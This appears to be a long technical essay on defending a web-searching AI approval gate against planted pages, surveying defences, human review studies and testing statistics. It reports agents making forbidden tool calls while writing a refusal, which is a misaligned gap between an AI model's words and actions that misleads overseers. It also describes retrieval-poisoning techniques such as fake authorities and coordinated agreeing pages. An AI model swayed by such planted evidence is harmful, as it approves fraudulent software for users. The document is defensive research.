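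Whether a fixed list is better than searching the web depends on how often attackers succeed and how many sound add-ons the list covers. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, suppose the list supports 60 per cent of the 990 sound add-ons and none of the 10 harmful ones, and the gate refuses everything else. It would wrongly refuse 396 add-ons, at a cost of 3,960. The gate that searched the web had a cost of 895 when nobody attacked it. If its false refusals stayed the same, attackers would have to raise its false approval rate from 2 to more than 17 per cent before the list had the lower cost. Without an attack, the list would need to cover about 91 per cent of sound add-ons to match the web search.

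### Databases in place of search

A gate can also query a database instead of searching for pages. For an add-on, the record might contain the publisher's name, the release date and whether the store has withdrawn the add-on. An attacker can't fit an instruction or a persuasive story into a date or a yes-or-no field.

Anthropic has given auto mode's classifier facts of this kind. The software checks whether any unsaved work exists before the agent runs a command that could discard it, and whether a repository is public before the agent sends code there. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that worked with Anthropic, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. Anthropic reports that the share the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic added such facts and new rules on handling data. The classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

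But the software can check facts like these for itself, while a public database depends on what people enter. An add-on's publisher supplies its description, and even a high download count may not mean much, as OpenClaw's malicious skills showed. A database can also lag behind events, as a search index does, and it covers only what somebody thought to record. Databases suit bets on sports results and share prices, but probably none records whether Zelenskyy wore a suit.

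### A separate reader with a short form

If the answer is only on the open web, an operator can split the work between two models. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes this pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A model with no tools reads the untrusted text. A second model, which has the tools, never sees that text and can only pass along the first model's results without reading them.

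A gate can't base its decision on search results it isn't allowed to read. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) addresses this by letting through only restricted types of data. For the invoice reader, the reading model might fill in a form with the date of the first release, the number of complaints and whether a named security company has audited it. The form would have no field that could carry an instruction from a web page to the deciding model.

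A false answer can still get through. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) concludes that an injection can't make such a system take an extra action, but it can change what the reading model reports. It also shows that labels tracking where data came from can fail when a program branches. A gate is a simple case, because its program either approves or refuses. A single wrong entry, such as "yes" for an audit that never took place, may be enough to make it take the wrong branch.

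The form therefore gives better protection against planted orders than against false evidence. The operator pays for at least one more model call and loses any information the form has no place for, such as a warning that only the latest version is dangerous. A free-text field would preserve that information but would also expose the gate to persuasive writing again.

Another design fixes the whole plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that such a plan can't use what the agent learns later unless the system allows new planning or limited feedback. A gate that searches the web needs to act on what it learns, so it would have to let untrusted content have at least a limited influence on its decision.

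### Trying the software instead of reading about it

For software, a gate can gather its own evidence. Caper, a gate built by Wu and colleagues, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It then gives a model a short report of which files changed, which protected files the command read and what connections it attempted. If the model refuses the command, the system restores the earlier state. The isolated run adds about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one.

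Praise on the web can't alter this report, but the report covers only one run, and a program could run harmlessly during the test and cause harm later. Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the gate, and they warn that a program might plant text in the report. A trial run also can't help the gate judge a bet or an advertiser's reputation. For the invoice reader, it might expose an attempt to send bank details to a stranger, but not a harmful update that the publisher releases next month.

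### What Lockdown Mode protects

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting for people who handle sensitive information. OpenAI made it available on ChatGPT's plans for organisations in February 2026 and on personal accounts from June. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker can't use a web request to send private data out.

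The setting protects the user's data but not the accuracy of the answer. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that a planted instruction in a stored page can still affect a response. A gate with this restriction might keep the company's bank details out of its web requests and still approve the fraudulent add-on.

The mode also has substantial drawbacks. It turns off ChatGPT's agent and deep research features, and search results may be limited, out of date or unavailable. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode. In organisations, administrators choose which connected apps remain available and may also be able to provide sources that OpenAI has indexed in advance, which is close to using a fixed list.

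### Would it be safer to ask a person?

People approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's August 2026 figures. The high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests are probably safe. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99 per cent of requests.

Better evidence comes from a study Anthropic ran through a research vendor with 1,053 paid testers. During each coding session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it in 143 cases (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89 per cent). The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

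Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about 5 per cent. If they had reviewed just those 116 and decided as they did in the study, people and classifier together would have stopped 89.6 per cent overall, hardly more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it published the study while making auto mode the default. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command, so they might be more careful at work. Still, the gap is far too large to be chance.

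People did better, though still poorly, in an independent study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. People who had to review every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these seven. In another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that exceeded the task. People in that group still approved 46.1 per cent of the seven.

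Some of those approvals may have been reasonable. Most people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, a call they hadn't requested but might have welcomed. Yan's participants also saw at most 18 plain-language prompts, while a programmer may see hundreds of technical ones.

Letting people write rules in advance didn't solve the problem. A third group in Yan's study could set each type of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

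Approval prompts often leave out what a person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

None of these studies asked people to judge whether an unfamiliar product was honest. A person who sees only the invoice reader's name has no more evidence than a gate that can't read the web. A person who searches for that name may find the same planted pages that a gate with web access would. Someone with time to investigate could do better, for instance by phoning the supposed auditor.

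That is practical only if the gate asks rarely. Trębacz and colleagues give an example from OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 agent actions would have needed a person's approval without the automated reviewer, but three did with it. People may also give more thought to larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

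## How can a gate weigh evidence that may be planted?

The operator of a gate that must read the web can limit the damage from planted pages by warning the model, filtering the search results, or having the model answer from each page separately and then combining the answers. The last method does comparatively well in tests and comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee holds only when enough honest pages cover the subject. There may be no honest pages about an add-on released three days ago. Checking who is behind a page would address that gap more directly, but there is little evidence of how well such checks work.

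### Warning the model

The simplest defence is to add a passage to the model's instructions. Chen and colleagues based one on guidance from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and tested it on three of their 13 models. They instructed the models to rank sources on a five-level scale, check that websites were authentic, find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim, and treat everything on the web as potentially hostile.

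They also ran the three models inside OpenClaw's standard set-up, which has its own instructions and tools. The table gives the average success of the six attacks.

| | No defence | Defence prompt | OpenClaw's standard set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt helped all three models, but not against every attack. On Gemini 3 Flash, it completely stopped attacks that used hidden false facts and cut the success rate of attacks that used three agreeing sources from 72.7 to 54.5 per cent. Attacks that used a false authority and two pages citing it succeeded in 65.9 per cent of cases without the prompt and 68.2 per cent with it, a difference of one case in 44. The prompt may have failed here because it asks for several independent sources, which this attack appears to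 supply. On MiniMax-M2.7, the prompt cut the same attack's success rate from 45.5 to 25.0 per cent.

OpenClaw's set-up made Gemini 3 Flash more vulnerable to a single false authority, which succeeded in 27.3 per cent of cases without OpenClaw and 59.1 per cent with it. The other two models became more resistant to that attack. Chen and colleagues didn't establish which part of OpenClaw caused these changes. They also had to tell the models to search, because MiniMax-M2.7 otherwise searched in only 0.3 per cent of cases. An operator who moves a tested model into different agent software therefore needs to test it again.

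This comparison didn't measure false refusals, which a cautious instruction can increase. A warning can also increase the errors it should prevent. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested an instruction to be careful about unreliable evidence, mainly on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. With one planted passage, the instruction raised the share of answers that endorsed the attacker's claim on two sets of factual questions, from 35 to 61 per cent on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 per cent on Natural Questions. A stronger model might respond better, but an operator can't assume that a sensible-sounding warning helps.

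Asking the model to review its own answer is probably not enough either. Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of their own answers about consumer technology from 0 to 1, and had GPT-5.4-mini rate the same answers as an outside auditor. After failed attacks, the models rated their answers 0.80 on average and the auditor rated them 0.75. After successful attacks, the averages were 0.61 from the models and 0.30 from the auditor. A second model may therefore notice problems the first misses, but it would need to see the gate's reasoning, not just a one-word verdict.

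### Filtering out planted text

An operator can also try to remove planted text before the model reads it. In the Reddit comment study, Zhang and colleagues first tried the bluntest filter, blocking eight sites that publish user-generated content, including Reddit and Wikipedia. Their research agent, Co-STORM, then read 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, because it didn't search more to replace the blocked pages. The average grade another model gave the reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

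That seems a small loss, although Zhang and colleagues suspect that the grades miss much of what forums contribute. A gate could lose more, because the first victim of a malicious add-on may well complain on a forum, and the block would hide that complaint. The block also wouldn't stop text planted on hacked websites or in public comments on sites that aren't on the list.

Having a language model screen each search result is more selective. Zhang and colleagues estimated that screening only user-generated pages would add 7 to 11 per cent to the number of model calls, and screening every page would add 33 to 61 per cent. They did not estimate how accurate the screening would be. A small model trained for the task would need less computation, but training it would require labelled examples of planted and genuine comments, and Zhang and colleagues know of no such collection.

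A filter for unnatural text would tend to discard real people's comments and keep the planted advertisements in this study. Some earlier attacks used strings of words that a computer had optimised to influence a model. These often looked like gibberish, so a common filter discards passages with high perplexity, meaning that a language model predicts them poorly. But the planted comments in this study were fluent advertising copy, while real forum users write informally. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 genuine ones and found that the planted ones had lower perplexity on average.

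Reversing the filter to discard well-written text wouldn't fix it. Given one planted and one genuine snippet, the best of three methods would identify the planted one about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. At that accuracy, the gate would also discard many honest reviews.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of manipulation in the finished reports. A report that promoted the attacker's product differed less from the clean report on the same question than clean reports on related questions differed from one another. The planted text changed too little of the report to stand out, and a gate's verdict contains even less to examine.

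Other filters look for unusual patterns in the set of search results. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that makes the model abstain when the search system's scores for the passages look suspicious. It caught 59 of 60 answers containing the attacker's claim when there was one planted passage, but none when there were five. Their system retrieved only five passages per question, so five planted ones could leave no honest passages for comparison. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) notes that aggressive filters can also discard useful passages when there is little planted text.

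### How far can one source move the result?

If no filter is reliable, a gate might at least limit each page's influence. *Manipulation-Resistant Prediction Market Derivatives with Language Models*, a post on a research forum for the Ethereum blockchain, derives such a limit for contracts whose price depends on a language model's estimate of an event's probability.

Suppose that the model's estimate P is a weighted average of the probabilities that n sources imply:

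P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where the weights add up to 1

If someone manipulates source i so that it implies pᵢ′ instead of pᵢ, the estimate changes by wᵢ × |pᵢ − pᵢ′|. Two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the change can't exceed wᵢ. With n equally weighted sources, the limit is 1/n for one manipulated source and m/n for m of them.

With ten sources and three planted ones, the estimate can therefore move by at most 0.3, which is a large shift for a gate that approves only when the probability of harm is below 1 per cent. If every honest page implies a 2 per cent probability of harm, three planted pages that imply zero reduce the average to 1.4 per cent, and the gate still refuses. But if every honest page implies 0.5 per cent, one planted page that implies certain harm raises the average to 10.45 per cent, and the gate refuses a sound add-on. Equal weights would protect this gate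 much better against false approvals than against false refusals.

Chen and colleagues used the same numbers in their test. When they replaced three of ten search results, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the invented product in 72.7 per cent of cases. That figure is a share of cases, while 0.3 limits the change in a probability, but the two are still hard to reconcile. The model never recommended an invented product without planted pages, so with equal weights its support for the product could have risen to 0.3 at most. A rule that required more than half would never have recommended it.

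### Why a model doesn't give each page one vote

The most likely explanation is that most of the ten pages contained no information about the product. The researchers had invented it, so the seven genuine results didn't mention it. All three pages that did were planted, so m/n among the relevant pages was 1. A gate is in the same position when it checks an obscure add-on, because ten results about invoice software don't give it ten sources on this particular invoice reader.

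A language model also doesn't give each search result a fixed weight. It reads the results as one text, and an impressive institution or a chain of citations can make one page count for more than several others. The forum post acknowledges that a model might not calculate its estimate as a weighted average.

The derivation also assumes that the sources are independent. If six honest blogs repeat a planted claim, the claim appears on seven of ten pages and the limit becomes 0.7, although the attacker wrote only one of them. The reverse mistake is to treat several pages by one author as separate confirmation. Gemini 3 Flash apparently did this when it discounted copies of a source but not pages that looked different.

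The post's second theorem replaces the weighted average with a model that updates its estimate as evidence arrives. If the model receives enough suitable evidence, a manipulator can expect to bias the result only slightly. But the proof assumes the manipulator can't see the other evidence, and anyone can run the same web search as a gate.

A reader of the post objected that the number of websites reporting something doesn't show whether it is true. The author replied that models give well-calibrated predictions when they have good sources, such as an approved list of websites. The reader answered that approved sources would make the model unnecessary. That goes a little too far, because a model can still find and interpret the relevant passage. But the objection is right about the bound, which limits each source's influence but doesn't show which sources deserve any.

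### Answering from each page separately

An operator can enforce equal votes by not letting the model read the pages together. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced this defence as RobustRAG. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages relevant to a question and a model answers from them. For a gate, the simplest version has three steps:

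1. The model reads one page at a time and answers "approve", "refuse" or "I don't know".
2. Ordinary software discards the "I don't know" answers.
3. The software counts the rest and follows the majority.

A planted page can then corrupt only its own answer, however persuasive it is. Let A be the number of honest pages that lead to a refusal, B the number that lead to an approval, and m the number of planted pages. The gate is certain to refuse if:

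A > B + m

If three of ten pages are planted, and six honest pages warn against the product while one recommends it, the warnings win six to four. This holds even if the attacker knows the model, the question and the defence. But if only one honest page contains a warning and the other six are about different products, the vote is three to one for approval. Xiang and colleagues say that useful honest passages must outnumber planted ones, and that otherwise even a person couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone.

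Open-ended answers are harder to count, so for these RobustRAG keeps only keywords that appear in enough separate answers, or combines the model's predictions one word at a time. With the keyword method and no planted text, Mistral-7B correctly answered 71 per cent of questions about recent news. Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer to 38 per cent of the questions, whatever an attacker put in one of ten passages. The guaranteed share was 69 to 71 per cent on multiple-choice questions, which are closer to a gate's task. These guaranteed shares are the minimum accuracy under such an attack. When the researchers ran actual attacks, the attackers' success rate fell from over 90 per cent to roughly 10 per cent.

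The method needs a separate model call for each page or small group of pages. It can also miss a danger that is clear only when the model reads two pages together, for example if one page reports that version 3.2 leaks bank details and another lists version 3.2 as the one the store now offers.

A majority vote can also be the wrong rule for a safety check. After a bad update, one new warning may be right while nine older reviews are out of date. An operator could let a single warning block the add-on, but a competitor would then need only one planted page to cause a false refusal.

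### How five defences did in an outside test

*DenialRAG* (2026), a paper about a new attack, also tested five published defences on six models. The tests used five kinds of attack on three sets of 100 questions, with one planted document per question. The table gives, for two of the models, the lowest and highest success rates across the 15 combinations of attack and question set.

| Defence | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 |
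|---|---|---|
| None | 37–90% | 40–99% |
| Paraphrase: rewords the question | 32–92% | 34–99% |
| TrustRAG: filters passages that conflict with the model's knowledge | 31–82% | 32–87% |
| InstructRAG: has the model analyse each passage before answering | 15–45% | 13–37% |
| AstuteRAG: combines the passages with the model's own knowledge | 31–77% | 4–12% |
| RobustRAG: combines separate answers | 4–29% | 8–37% |

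RobustRAG was the most consistent, leaving between 3 and 44 per cent across all six models. AstuteRAG did better on GPT-5.2 but left GPT-5-mini highly vulnerable. According to *RAGSentinel* (2026), AstuteRAG first asks the model what it already knows, then checks where that agrees or conflicts with the passages. The model will know little about a new add-on, so such a defence has little to check the passages against. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of AstuteRAG and TrustRAG.

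The figures need some care because *DenialRAG* counted an attack as successful whenever the attacker's answer appeared in the response, even if the response mentioned it only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong found that, on 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 responses both with and without TrustRAG, so the defence seemed useless. When another model judged whether each response endorsed the false answer, the number fell from 35 without TrustRAG to 11 with it.

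The total stayed at 60 because TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses and added it to 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of responses. They confirmed 16 of the removals as improvements and six of the additions as new failures. The other 14 additions only mentioned the false answer. A defence can therefore help overall and still cause mistakes that the unprotected model didn't make.

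On HotpotQA, where questions often need facts from more than one passage, the attacks succeeded against an unprotected GPT-5.2 in 66 to 99 per cent of cases. With the RobustRAG defence, all five rates were between 32 and 37 per cent. Since the rates were nearly the same for weak and strong attacks, some of the remaining failures may come from the defence rather than the attacks.

### Newer guarantees

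*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a separate answer from each page, but uses these answers to choose which pages the model may read together. A second model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares every pair of answers. Software then finds the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are equally large, it picks the one with higher-ranked search results. The main model reads the pages in that group and gives the final answer.

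The model therefore keeps the full text of the chosen pages, which makes this method better suited to long answers. With GPT-4o-mini and ten pages, its accuracy on recent news questions was 76 per cent without an attack, compared with 77 per cent for an undefended system and 71 per cent for RobustRAG. When the top result contained planted instructions, its accuracy was 70 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for the undefended system and 68 per cent for RobustRAG. On the smaller models that the researchers timed, the extra steps took less than half a second per question with ten pages.

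The mathematical guarantee applies when attackers control at most a fifth of the pages and the contradiction model makes few enough mistakes. Under those conditions, the chance that a planted page gets through shrinks as the number of pages grows. With a perfect contradiction model, the method would work as long as fewer than half the pages were planted.

PRA-RAG instead guarantees that planted passages can shift the combined meaning only by a limited amount, as long as most of the small groups it forms from the passages contain no planted text. It turns each group into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for a region containing more than half of the groups. For example, ten passages form 45 possible pairs. If two passages are planted, 28 pairs are clean, which is a majority, but if three are planted, only 21 are.

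PRA-RAG cut attack success to 1 per cent on one question set when a fifth of the passages were planted, and it answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly. Its guarantee limits how much the answer's meaning can change, but doesn't ensure that the answer is correct. "The audit found a fault" and "the audit found no fault" may be close in meaning by this measure, although a gate should treat them very differently. Tan and colleagues also designed the defence mainly for false information, not planted orders.

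In Chen and colleagues' strongest attacks, three pages in ten are planted. That is more than the fifth that *ReliabilityRAG* allows, and too many for PRA-RAG's guarantee with pairs to hold.

### Who is behind the pages?

All these methods count or compare pages, so an attacker can gain by publishing more pages. Chen and colleagues argue that a defence should also examine where evidence comes from. They propose tracking provenance, checking whether sources are independent, and following citations back to their origin, but didn't test any of these checks.

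To check provenance, the gate would try to find out who published a page, when, and on what basis. For the invoice reader, it could look up when the reviewer's web address was registered, how long the publisher has been releasing software, and whether the supposed auditor lists the audit on its own site. To check independence, the gate would look for shared owners, wording or publication dates. To check citations, it would trace three reviews to the same original claim and count that claim once. In the earlier example with three favourable reviews by one author, the probability of harm would then stay at 3.6 per cent instead of falling to 0.4, and the gate would refuse.

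A gate needs to check a suspect page against information from somewhere else. Chen and colleagues' defence prompt told models to check a website's authenticity, but the models mostly had only the search results to check it with. With the prompt, the success rate of a single false authority fell from 25.0 to 4.5 per cent on MiniMax-M2.7, but only from 27.3 to 25.0 per cent on Gemini 3 Flash. Without such instructions, models may hardly distinguish between sources. According to Tom's Guide, Zhang told 404 Media that AI search systems treat a random Reddit comment and a government website as about equally credible.

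Researchers disagree about whether search ranking is a useful sign of reliability. Shen and colleagues treat it as one, because search companies have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. Xiang and colleagues don't rely on rankings or dates, because attackers can manipulate both. Shen and colleagues' argument is good for popular subjects, but a high rank is weak evidence about a new add-on, because few other pages compete with the ones about it.

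Publisher history has limits too, since an honest newcomer has no track record and a good record doesn't rule out a harmful update. It is also much harder to prove that two sites are independent than that they are connected. A shared owner clearly connects them, but sites with different registered owners could still belong to one scammer. The forum post suggests using cryptography to certify that data came from a particular website. That would expose a forged copy, but the genuine site could still be wrong.

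These checks also take more work than the attack. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker publishes a few coordinated pages once, while the gate has to check provenance for every query. Some of the work can wait until after a decision. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, treats traceback as a separate stage after retrieval, ranking and answering. An operator who has traced a bad approval to a group of pages could exclude them from later decisions.

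### Attackers who know the defence

Most of the figures so far come from attacks that weren't designed to beat the defence being tested. Chen and colleagues used the same planted pages with and without their warning prompt, and Zhang and colleagues didn't rewrite their comments to get past the filters. A scammer whose add-on the gate refuses can try again and learn from any explanation the gate gives. Xiang and colleagues say they want a guarantee because many defences looked strong until someone who knew how they worked attacked them.

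*ReliabilityRAG* tests one adaptive attack, aimed at the contradiction check. The test used Mistral-7B and a version of the defence that samples from 50 pages, favouring high-ranked ones. When the planted page ranked first, it got into the final selection for 72.4 per cent of questions, up from 61.4 per cent for an ordinary attack. Answer accuracy didn't fall, because the altered page was less persuasive to the model. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one such strategy, and that a page might seem harmless alone but mislead the model when read alongside others.

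Even an ordinary planted page survived the selection for 61.4 per cent of questions when it ranked first, which is worrying in itself. When it ranked fiftieth, it survived for only 0.8 per cent. Much of the protection in this version therefore depends on the attacker failing to rank highly.

Two filters have also been tested against adaptive attacks. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) describes a filter based on attention, which measures how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. Adaptive attacks got past it in 22 per cent of cases on average and 35 per cent at most. The test used 20 questions from each set, chosen where possible because earlier attacks had worked on them when there was no defence. The attacks needed a lot of computing time. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tested its RAGuard filter on planted texts that GPT-4 or human writers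 had reworded to look more ordinary. This is a milder test than letting an attacker keep trying until something gets through.

RobustRAG's guarantee covers every adaptive attack within its limit on the number of planted passages. An attacker's obvious response is to plant more.

### When the evidence disagrees

If the pages conflict, the gate can pass the decision to a person. Shen and colleagues suggest a similar step for future work but haven't tested it. Their method could detect when two large groups of highly ranked pages contradict each other, then describe both views or ask the user a question. When the two groups are equally large, the current version follows the one with the higher-ranked pages.

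A gate could also refer a case to a person when several models disagree, as Kota proposes for betting questions, or when a detector makes the model abstain. In Dahal and Xiong's test with one planted passage, 59 of the 60 answers containing the attacker's claim would then have gone to a person.

Disagreement between sources is a useful warning only if the gate's search finds some honest evidence. If the search returns only three planted pages about the invoice reader, the sources agree and the gate doesn't ask anyone about the case. The operator would also need to refer cases with too few independent sources, and those cases would include most honest newcomers.

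Attackers can also create disagreement on purpose. A competitor who can't get the gate to refuse the invoice reader might plant enough complaints to send every request for it to human review, and the tool's publisher could lose customers from the delay alone. The operator can reduce this risk by running the independence check first, so that ten complaints from one author count as one. The person who reviews the case should then see the conflicting pages and what the gate found about who published them.

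## How would one find out whether a gate holds up?

To test a gate, an operator has to run the complete gate on cases with and without planted pages, and count both false approvals and false refusals. A small test proves little, even if the gate makes no errors. A gate that refuses all ten malicious add-ons in a test might still approve a quarter of such add-ons in the long run.

### Four versions of each case

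A test needs both harmful and sound add-ons to measure how often the gate approves harmful ones and rejects sound ones. Each add-on also needs a baseline run with ordinary search results.

| | Ordinary results | Planted pages added |
|---|---|---|
| Sound add-on | Should approve | Should approve despite false accusations |
| Harmful add-on | Should refuse | Should refuse despite false praise |

Without clean runs as a baseline, an operator can't tell whether an attack caused a refusal or the gate would have refused anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every invented skill, but it also gave no useful answer in the clean runs, so its refusals were less impressive than they first looked.

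Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) give another example in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They tested five models on harmful requests that the models could carry out with software tools. Command R 7B had the lowest rate of unsafe actions, at 11 per cent, partly because it often used no tool at all. It used a tool for only 11 per cent of the harmful requests, unsafely each time, and for 40 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 83 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B.

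### Record the action as well as the words

A model can explain why an action is wrong and take it anyway. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, as agents in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. Every model sometimes refused a request in its written answer after making the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the instructions told the models to check that an action was authorised.

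*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) reports that seven small models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6 per cent of their harmful tool calls. Gupta and colleagues gave models the same requests with and without tools, and found that models with tools took an unsafe action on between 10 and 52 per cent of the harmful requests they refused in conversation.

In these studies the user asked for something harmful, whereas a gate's user is usually honest and the harmful content is in the web pages. But a gate's model could likewise write a sensible warning about the invoice reader and then output "approve". So the test should record the verdict the gate's code received and whether the installation went ahead.

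A test should also record attempts that other software stopped. Cartagena and Teixeira added software that blocked forbidden calls, and the models attempted those calls just as often as they did without it. Counting only completed actions would have made it look as though the models were attempting fewer forbidden calls.

### Test the gate that will actually run

A model's test results without web search may not hold once it can search. For *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy built HarmURLBench, a collection of 1,405 real web pages matched to 320 kinds of harmful request. They gave eight freely downloadable models the requests with and without a relevant page. The share of harmful answers rose from 28.7 per cent without a page to 47.1 per cent when the model fetched one.

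Even pages that argued against the harmful behaviour raised the average harm score, from 1.80 to 2.25 on a scale of 1 to 5, while pages on unrelated subjects did not. The opposing pages had a much smaller effect on most of the commercial models, less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet. These results don't measure whether a gate can be deceived, but they are a good reason not to rely on safety tests that left out the search tool.

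The wording of the operator's instructions matters too. In Cartagena and Teixeira's test, changing it shifted the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive.

The surrounding software can make a gate look safe by accident. When Chen and colleagues first ran Gemini 3 Flash in OpenClaw's standard set-up, it searched in only 29 per cent of cases. A model that doesn't search can't read a planted page, so its attack success rate would have been low whether or not it could resist one. OpenClaw's instructions also caused DeepSeek-V4-Flash to give no answer to 60 per cent of single questions. Chen and colleagues changed the set-up to remove both problems, which made their comparison of models fairer. An operator should instead test the software unchanged and count skipped searches and missing verdicts as results, because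 a real gate would have to deal with them.

Published scores often lack the details needed to judge whether they apply to a particular gate. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes papers that report different numbers for the same model on the same test, often without enough information to explain the difference. Chen and colleagues list the exact version of every model because a provider can change which version a product name refers to. An operator needs to repeat the test after such a change, and after any change to the search tool or the instructions.

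### What zero failures prove

Suppose that a gate approves a share p of malicious add-ons. If the cases are independent, the chance that it approves none of n malicious add-ons is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which rearranges to p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were above this limit, a clean record would happen less than one time in twenty. For large n, the limit is about 3/n. The table applies the formula to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never accepted an invented skill or recommended an invented product in Chen and colleagues' tests.

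| Test | Cases without a failure | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw skills, three agreeing pages | 10 | 26% |
| Skills for three products | 18 | 15% |
| OpenClaw skills, five types of attack | 26 | 11% |
| Main test, any one type of attack | 44 | 6.6% |
| Main test, all six types of attack | 264 | 1.1% |

The skill tests are therefore poor evidence that Claude's failure rate is low enough for a gate. The earlier cost example assumed that a gate approves 2 per cent of harmful requests. An operator would need 149 attacked cases without a failure to show, at this level of confidence, that the rate is no higher than that, or 236 cases if one attack succeeded. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1 per cent would take 299 cases without a failure.

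The usual error bar hides this problem because it is calculated from the observed failure rate. When that rate is zero, the error bar has no width and the result looks certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several methods on yes-or-no results, including the bootstrap, a common method that repeatedly resamples the results. With 15 cases, the bootstrap's 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 69 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the Wilson interval.

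### Why 264 cases may count for fewer

The limit of 1.1 per cent for Claude is too optimistic for a gate. Half of the 264 cases used hidden orders, hidden facts or false snippets, which rarely worked on any model. A scammer would choose the most effective attack. Claude faced each type of attack only 44 times, so the limit for that attack is 6.6 per cent.

The cases are also related, because Chen and colleagues used the same 44 questions for all six attacks. If a model already knows the leading password managers well, it may resist every attack on that question, and the sixth success adds little to the first. A standard approximation reduces the number of cases to:

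n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of cases per question, and ρ measures how closely their results are related, from 0 for independent cases to 1 for identical results. With six cases per question and a ρ of 0.2, the 264 cases count as only 132 independent ones, and the limit doubles to 2.2 per cent. With a ρ of 1, they count as 44. The true ρ for Claude is unknown because Claude never failed in these cases, so there are no failures from which to estimate it.

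The 18 skill cases have the same weakness, because they are six tasks, each repeated for three products. If a model's answer depended only on the task, they would count as six independent cases, and the limit would be 39 per cent.

Guerra and colleagues accounted for such relationships in their analysis of the live data-void experiment, and found that topics differed a good deal. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for related questions gives unreliable error bars in small tests. An operator learns more from testing a new add-on than from trying a sixth attack on one already tested.

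Repeating the same case still helps show whether a verdict is stable. Guerra and colleagues questioned each model daily and waited until more than 80 per cent of its results matched the previous run. A gate whose verdicts changed on up to a fifth of cases would give a persistent applicant a good chance of eventual approval.

The formula gives a limit only for attacks like those tested, however large the sample. The operator therefore also needs people who know how the gate works to look for new kinds of attack.

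### Why a gate shouldn't grade itself

When Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of their own answers, the models gave higher scores than an outside grader, GPT-5.4-mini, that followed the same instructions. On a scale of 0 to 1, the gap was 0.312 when the attack had succeeded and 0.049 when it had failed. Self-ratings were therefore less reliable after a successful attack, which is when an operator would most need them to be accurate.

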